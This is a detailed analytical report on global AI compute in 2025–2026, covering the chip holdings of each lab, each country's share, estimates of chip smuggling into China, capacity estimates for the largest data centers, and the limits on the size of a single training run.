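| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
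| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centers |

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an April 2026 memo to investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for itself (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was arguing that it had an advantage in computing, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power. Those chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Anthropic gets fewer H100e from each gigawatt than OpenAI does.

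Amazon's data centers in Indiana and Mississippi gave Anthropic up to about 670,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above 1 million is plausible. Its reported spending on cloud computing suggests a lower total. It paid $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although its power was supposedly about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and TPUs and Trainium chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The spending could therefore be consistent with a total above 1 million, but the gap is a good reason to take the wide range seriously.

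For Google DeepMind, the question is how much of Google's computing the lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning served its cloud business in 2025. DeepMind uses some of that half too, because Google's cloud business includes the Gemini models it sells to companies. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

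3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The two percentages are largely guesswork, and Epoch AI's ranges for them are 20–61% and 40–81%. DeepMind could easily have had more computing power than OpenAI.

Meta's AI lab shares the company's chips with the recommender systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. In mid-2025, industry analysts guessed that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about half of the 1.7 million H100e that Meta had running, with a range of one third to four fifths, plus a small amount that Meta may have rented. SpaceXAI's share is the easiest to estimate, since it used nearly all of its own chips and most were at its two Colossus data centers in Memphis. In its documentation, Epoch AI uses a slightly higher figure of 635,000 H100e to allow for the possibility that part of an expansion was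 already running.

Epoch AI has no formal estimates for the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly grown a lot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI predicted in a memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Other forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put both companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts. At the computing power per watt estimated for Anthropic in 2025, 3 gigawatts would be 2.6 million H100e and 6 gigawatts would be 5.2 million. Newer chips would raise these numbers.

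### Who uses the rest?

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers' total was 38% of that. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were running. Google and Meta would then also have had fewer running chips for their labs, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the running stock (51% without this adjustment). They probably used less than half of the running stock in either case, though only slightly less if installation took two quarters.

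Google and Meta used much of the rest themselves. By Epoch AI's median estimates of their shares, Meta's recommender systems took about 0.8 million H100e, and Google's search, advertising, maps and other products outside DeepMind's work took about 0.7 million. Cloud companies also rented chips to smaller AI developers and to businesses that run freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's. Other chips are used for image and video generation, biology, robotics and self-driving cars. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but nobody outside the companies knows how much computing those labs use. No public source gives a full breakdown.

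OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the running stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their share is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% within five, after which they could grow only as fast as the total.

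### Research, final training runs and inference

OpenAI spent almost three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this half amounted to roughly 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic still spent most of its computing budget on research and training that year.

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which about $480 million (9.6%) went to final training runs. Both dollar figures are uncertain. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion that press reports described as training costs, plus research computing that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, or $2 billion in total. If the period were three years, the $5 billion would become $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8%.

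The cost of the runs is even less certain. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of them, and Epoch AI estimated its cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of every range gives $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is only about a quarter of the $5 billion, so final runs were very likely a minority of the spending.

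A final run can use more than a tenth of a developer's chips, because the 9.6% is an average over a year and a run lasts only a few months. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. OpenAI's power figures imply that it had about 100,000 H100e at the start of that year and nearly 400,000 at the end, so it may have had around 200,000 in the middle. In that case, the run's 40,000–100,000 H100s were between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips. The fraction would be smaller if OpenAI had as many chips as its spending suggests.

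Denain and Wu's figures for the two Chinese developers they studied don't make it clearer what is normal. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the estimated training cost of one family of video models. Without those models, the figure is 12.2%, close to those for Z.ai and OpenAI, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research behind the video models.

### How contracts move chips between rivals

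Under the May 2026 deal, Anthropic pays SpaceX, xAI's new parent, $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. That is nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The chips were already installed and powered, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for deliveries or construction.

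SpaceX could spare them because it was expanding quickly. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, which Epoch AI estimates left around 1.1 million for its own AI lab. It has since found other customers. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. The GPUs are probably Blackwells, in which case they would equal about 280,000 H100e and Google would pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, so Google was apparently willing to pay around three times as much to get chips soon.

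The same contracts can commit chips to one customer for years. SemiAnalysis describes five-year cloud contracts as typical for OpenAI's suppliers, and an owner that has rented out its chips can't simply take them back for its own training run. A developer that wanted a larger run than its own supply allows would have to find chips that aren't under contract or pay another user to give them up.

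## Which countries hold the chips?

About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. China is second, with estimates of its share ranging from 5% to 15% depending on how researchers assign chips to countries. Some trace chips through customs to the country that received them. Others use the location of the owner's headquarters, or add up the large data centers they know of in each country. The choice of method matters for a pause because a government can most easily inspect chips on its own territory, but a company can train on chips almost anywhere.

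### Deliveries, owners and known sites

Most AI chips cross several borders before anyone switches them on. TSMC makes the majority of them in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers, often in a third country. In principle, the amount in any one country is simple to work out:

compute in a country ≈ domestic production + imports − exports

In October 2026 Epoch AI released AI Chip Imports, a database that estimates each country's share of AI compute from customs records and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the resulting estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If those shares hold for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 14 million would be in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere.

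Customs records generally give a shipment's value and broad category rather than the chip model, so researchers have to estimate computing power from dollar value. AI servers can also share a category with other computers. A chip that secretly leaves a country is still counted there.

Mainland Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, based on the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Epoch AI thinks they bought. American companies own a larger share of the stock than the United States holds. The five hyperscalers had 71%, or nearly 80% with CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla included, while 72% was delivered to the United States. If both figures are right, American companies own more than a million H100e in other countries, which would be at least a third of all the compute outside the United States and China.

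The last method is the site count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of known GPU clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the leading scientific supercomputers, had only small shares.

| Method | Period | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
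| Deliveries | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Dollar values have to stand in for chip counts |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | nearly 80% | just over 5% | Smuggled chips left out |
| Known large sites | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Only 10–20% of world capacity covered |

### Why the figures for China differ

Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between 5% and 10%. By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.1 million H100e through legal imports and its own production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, which raises China's total to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips, so counting them as China's reduces other countries' totals and leaves the world total unchanged. Epoch AI added them to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, after it had published the 5% figure.

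The match with the customs figure is only approximate, and some of it may be coincidence because the two figures cover different periods. China's share would be 7% using the low end of the smuggling estimate and almost 14% using the high end.

The 15% from the site count is less reliable, because the dataset misses most of the world's capacity and may not miss the same fraction in each country. China has a fifth as much compute as the United States in the dataset, but about a seventh in the customs estimate. If the customs estimate is right, the dataset only had to include 1.4 times as large a fraction of China's capacity as of America's to give 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on AI systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. That is reasonable for the amount of compute in China, but it doesn't make 15% a lower bound on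 China's share, since the dataset also leaves out much American compute. The date also matters, because the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 and American companies bought most of the new chips.

Even with the smuggled chips, China as a whole had only about as much compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI alone.

### How much did smugglers bring in?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before April 2025, when the US government began to require licenses for H20s too. They got only about 220,000 H100e, at roughly $80,000 each. In the largest smuggling case, the servers cost less than $18,000 per H100e from the manufacturer. Resale prices in China can be up to twice as high, but smuggled chips still cost much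 less than H20s for the same amount of arithmetic. The difference is smaller for inference, because the H20 has good memory.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It calculates the amount smuggled in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from chips on sale inside it.

On the export side, Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's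 data centers.

Epoch AI then assumed that journalists and investigators had noticed about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. On its own, this would raise the total to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI also applied a discount because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. With both adjustments, the median was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

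The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to a trade that passes through shell companies in several countries. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further cases in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. This evidence supports a detection rate well below 100%, but it isn't enough to tell whether the rate is 10% or 50%.

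The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raised the upper limit per seller to about 40,000 a year for the months after the H20 restrictions, when one seller sold almost $400 million worth of chips, according to *The Financial Times*. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

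Epoch AI averaged the simulated values from the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either estimate because high values from one side can offset low values from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent, and some may not be. For example, reporters who miss smugglers outside China probably also miss some of the smugglers' customers inside it. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

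Two other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The overlap is weak evidence, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS model. Epoch AI's total is only about a quarter higher than Zakaria's in number of chips. The gap in H100e is larger, mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

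Trade statistics offer a way to check for chip smuggling without relying on indictments or news reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This gap is consistent with smuggling, since the exporter has a reason to hide the shipment and the Chinese importer doesn't.

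Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that travels through Singapore can appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Importers also tend to include shipping and insurance in the value, though that couldn't explain a sixfold difference. If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, it would be about 130,000 H100e at the price of H100s, or about 200,000 if most were Blackwells. That would put between a fifth and a third of the median estimate through a single route. The trade data therefore make very low estimates of smuggling hard to believe, but they are little help in determining whether the total was 400,000 or 1 million.

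At the median estimate, smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's compute but more than a third of China's. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips and compares them to one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Chips in Hong Kong and chips for rent abroad

In November 2026, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. The US government now allows some H200 sales to China, but Beijing doesn't want to rely more on American technology and has withheld approval for large-scale imports. At one H100e per chip, the stockpile equals about a third of the compute China had at the end of 2025. Some of the stored chips may be the same H200s that Nvidia was holding at that time.

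Whether the chips warehoused in Hong Kong count as China's depends on the definition. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the chips still need Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Counting them would add about 1.5 percentage points to China's share of the world total of 40 million H100e. They can't be used for training while they are in storage, but if Beijing changed its mind and let them in, Chinese companies could get them much sooner than newly made chips.

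Export approvals are a poor measure of deliveries. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites House committee figures showing that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. He also cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report recounted by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Megaspeed, which has data centers in Malaysia, and the Malaysian company Aolani have reportedly provided cloud computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

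All three methods leave this compute out of China's share. Customs data counts it under Malaysia, ownership data under whoever bought the chips, and a site count under the country where the building stands. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it too. There is no public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but it could be large compared with what they have at home. The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed alone would equal 86,000 to 220,000 H100e, depending on the model, though not all of them necessarily served Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like requiring providers to identify their customers.

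On November 19, 2026, the US government issued a rule to close this route. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a license to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. Crawford cites another Reuters report that the limits could delay some Chinese model releases, which suggests that rented compute had become important for training.

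### China's own chips

Huawei chips account for more than half of the compute that China acquired legally through 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, before moving largely to the 910C in 2025. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors, and many are defective because its process is immature, export controls keep it from buying the best equipment, and large chips like the Ascend are especially hard to make without defects.

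Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia sells about 18 million H100e this year, roughly what the growth in world sales implies, Huawei would produce at most about 0.7 million. That would be around a third more than in 2025, in a year when world sales probably more than doubled.

By 2028 Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei that year and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in 10 times as much memory as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

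Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses these chips and is among China's largest. Its estimated capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, up from 19,000 in mid-2025. The computing equipment needs about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, nearly twice what OpenAI needed per H100e at the end of 2025.

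Epoch AI used satellite images to date the opening of each building. Spinning fans on the cooling towers leave colored streaks in the images, which show that a building is in use. The images don't show how many chips are inside, so Epoch AI also relied on company disclosures and a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district were occupied. If Huawei had filled every rack at its own site, the total would be about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open.

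TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. At the speed Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, they would equal about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

### The Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia

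About 18% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, by the customs estimate. Malaysia has become an important destination, importing $2.74 billion worth of GPUs in April 2025 alone, according to Taiwanese trade data cited in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. That is nearly equal to the entire two-year gap in Malaysia's server trade with China, so most of the chips probably stayed in Malaysia, at least at first.

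The Gulf states and Europe had little AI compute in mid-2025 but planned very large data centers. Epoch AI's list of planned sites at the time includes a 1-gigawatt site in France, a 500-megawatt project by the Saudi company Humain, and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have more than twice the capacity of all OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025. The Abu Dhabi campus could hold roughly 20 million H100e in 2030, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025, if construction finishes on time and the chips of 2030 use only about a quarter as much power per H100e as OpenAI's did. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will run it with several American companies, so American developers could use much of the compute even though it is in the Emirates.

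## How much computing power stands at a single site?

The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, a little under 4% of the roughly 40 million sold worldwide by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they have the same chip owner or operator and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometers. The buildings don't have to share a network, so a site can have much more computing power than a single training run there could use.

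### From cooling fans to chips

Companies rarely publish how many chips a site has, but satellite images can help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The chips give off so much heat that most AI data centers need rows of large fans outside or on the roof, which are visible in the images along with the backup generators and electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that such images could help verify future international agreements on AI, since permits and company statements aren't reliable enough on their own.

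Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from the fans to a site's IT power, which is the power available to its computing equipment. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model takes a unit's type, size and number of fans and gives the amount of heat it can remove. Then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

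The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies. In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

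Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. The model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 megawatts.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, so Epoch AI uses construction progress, company statements and permits instead. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the generators' number and size. Backup power often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest sites it increasingly covers only part of that demand.

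### A worked example

Stargate Abilene in Texas is one of the best-documented sites. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The site has eight buildings. Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. For companies other than hyperscalers, Epoch usually assumes that total peak power is 1.4 times IT power, which would leave 105 megawatts per building for computing. Crusoe, which built the site, reported 103.

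At about 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e per GB200, one building works out as follows:

103,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts per chip ≈ 49,300 chips

49,300 chips × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 per building, or 1.02 million for all eight.

The result depends heavily on the type of chip. If the same building held H100s, which need about 1,450 watts each, it would have only 71,000 H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips are less efficient. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

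### The record since August 2024

| Date | Largest known site | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 H100e |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
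| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.11 million |
| By early December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million |

Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true date 80% of the time. Fairwater Atlanta may also have held the record briefly around June 2026, but the dates are too uncertain to tell.

The table leaves out Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, which was on Epoch AI's own list in June 2026. According to that list, Prometheus took the record in February and again in May, when it reached 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, lowers the May figure to 419,000. Meta has put many of the chips in large weatherproof tents, and several tents that looked complete from above in May were not yet running. At the end of August, infrared drone video showed heat coming from only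 four of the six tents in one group.

Epoch AI's June analysis found that the record had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. Two of its ten data points were the Prometheus records, but the trend holds without them. The record in the table grew almost 15-fold from September 2024 to early December 2026, which is also a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI also tested how much errors in the data could affect its estimate, and got growth rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

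The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The largest site's computing power has grown faster than world chip sales, which have risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, so the largest site holds a growing share of the stock.

### Which sites have passed a million?

Colossus 2 has more than 1 million H100e of computing power. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. At 2.53 H100e each, those 440,000 chips equal 1.11 million H100e. The filing presented the expansion as the next phase, so Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* looked for signs that SpaceX had installed those chips. By mid-June, the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about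 900, but the full set of chips would need 946. If cooling was the limit, the site could have run only about 1 million H100e in June. It has since grown well past that.

Abilene probably has too. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which hold about 764,000 H100e. It gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates that they opened around November 1. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 opened about seven months after that. But Epoch AI's timeline now puts Building 3's opening in late May, eight months after September, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to late November.

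Prometheus has not reached 1 million H100e. In June, Epoch AI expected it to do so in October 2026, but now expects it to pass that level in 2028. The latest estimate is 770,000 at the end of November, and even that assumes that two gas power plants opened on schedule. New Carlisle has about 818,000 H100e, and Fairwater Atlanta has 769,000.

### The next large sites

All the capacities in this table are Epoch AI's projections.

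| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | 2.0 million in October 2027 | 2.0 million in October 2027 | First building six months late |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (probably Meta) | 1.0 million in November 2026, 3.5 million a year later | 2.3 million when complete | First step missed, final size cut |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1.7 million in March 2028 | 1.7 million in March 2028 | None |
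| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028, 5.2 million a year later | About a year late or more |

Colossus 2 is also still growing. In August, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.8 million H100e by February 2027. By early December, it was about halfway from its June level to that figure.

Epoch AI's *Goodnight* moved the opening of the Goodnight site's first building from June to December 2026 but kept the October 2027 date for the whole site. Four of the six buildings, with most of the computing power, would therefore have to open between February and October 2027. Cleanview reports that Google has confirmed its involvement and that the last two buildings will get all their electricity from gas turbines on the site. A wait for gas turbines delayed the tents at Prometheus.

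On October 30, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected final size of Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI now expects the site to use about 200,000 B300s alongside fewer of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The site can't have reached the 1 million H100e expected in November, because it would then have been among the five largest sites in early December.

At Hyperion, three of the nine main buildings looked complete in September, but none of them were running. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* takes its dates from the local utility's schedule for new gas power plants. Some buildings may open before the end of 2028 if Meta finds other power for them.

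Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site could be larger than any of these in the first half of 2028. In July, Epoch AI projected that it would have 4.5 million H100e by the second quarter of 2028, ten times what it had in July.

These projections suggest that the record will grow more slowly for a while. If it kept growing 3.3× a year, the largest site would have nearly 5 million H100e by the end of 2027, but Goodnight, the largest site with a firm projection for that year, would have only 2 million. The projected capacities are less certain than the power figures because they depend on chips that companies haven't installed yet. Epoch AI assumes that Hyperion will need less than half as much power per H100e as Colossus 2 does now.

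### How much of the world's stock do these sites hold?

Epoch AI estimated that the sites in its database held 26% of the world's AI computing power at the end of March 2026. It divided the 5.2 million H100e at operating sites by the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Counting sales only through 2025 allows three months for installation. The 26% excludes unfinished buildings.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported a similar share in July but a much larger total. According to this account of Epoch AI's data, more than 60 sites in operation or under construction had about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed computing power. If 12 million were 27%, the world would have had 44 million H100e installed in July, which is probably more than chip makers had sold by the autumn. Most likely, the 12 million includes planned capacity that the 27% leaves out.

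Epoch AI's estimate for December 3, 2026 is much higher, at 46% of deployed computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the increase came from adding sites to the database, which now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest need about 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, and at that rate all 99 would have around 17 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, about 37 million were running worldwide. This roughly matches the extrapolation from chip sales with a three-month delay, although smaller sites may have older chips that need more power per H100e.

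The five largest sites have 4.9 million H100e, or about 13% of those 37 million. The rest is spread over many smaller sites, and Epoch AI has probably missed many of those below 100 megawatts.

### Why one run can't use a whole site

A site's total is an upper bound on the number of chips a single run there could use. Some of the chips may not be on the same fast network. Prometheus, for example, stretches the full length of a business park and includes tents, ordinary buildings and space in other companies' data centers. Even if a network connects every server, the owner may divide the chips among many jobs.

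Mixing chip generations reduces the usable total further. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, which add up to 276,000 H100e. Chips in a training run usually have to exchange results before any of them can continue. If each chip got the same amount of work, the B200s would spend most of their time waiting, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100s. Engineers can give faster chips more work, but that complicates the run.

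Many sites also have several users. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater sites as serving OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI researchers and its Copilot products. A company with a site to itself still needs chips for experiments and inference, and some chips are always idle or under repair. Epoch AI estimates that a data center's average power draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity.

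The limit applies only to runs that stay within one site. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites to train models across them. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Amazon's chips for Anthropic as one cluster spread over three states.

Abilene is better suited than most sites to one large training run. OpenAI is its only user, the buildings are nearly identical, and its two chip models, the B200 and B300, have the same 8-bit speed. If a fast enough network joined all eight buildings, and OpenAI moved its other work elsewhere, a run could use most of the site's 1.02 million H100e. If each building had a separate network, the limit would be about 127,000 H100e, which is more than the high estimate for GPT-4.5.

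## What limits the number of chips in one run?

Chips on the same fast network can train one model together, but they have to stay synchronized. In each step, they process a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and calculate the gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each parameter to improve the model's predictions. They then update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values. Because the steps have to happen in order, extra chips speed up a run only if they can share the work within a step.

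### How chips share the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the four ways developers can divide a training step across chips. One applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

| Method | What each group of chips gets | What the chips exchange |
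|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial results, after every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group's layers, which the next group needs as input |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to an expert and results on their way back, in every layer |

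Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent exchanges, so engineers keep it among chips with the fastest links. Nvidia calls these links NVLink, and in 2024 they usually joined eight GPUs. Nvidia's newer GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72, each with up to 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

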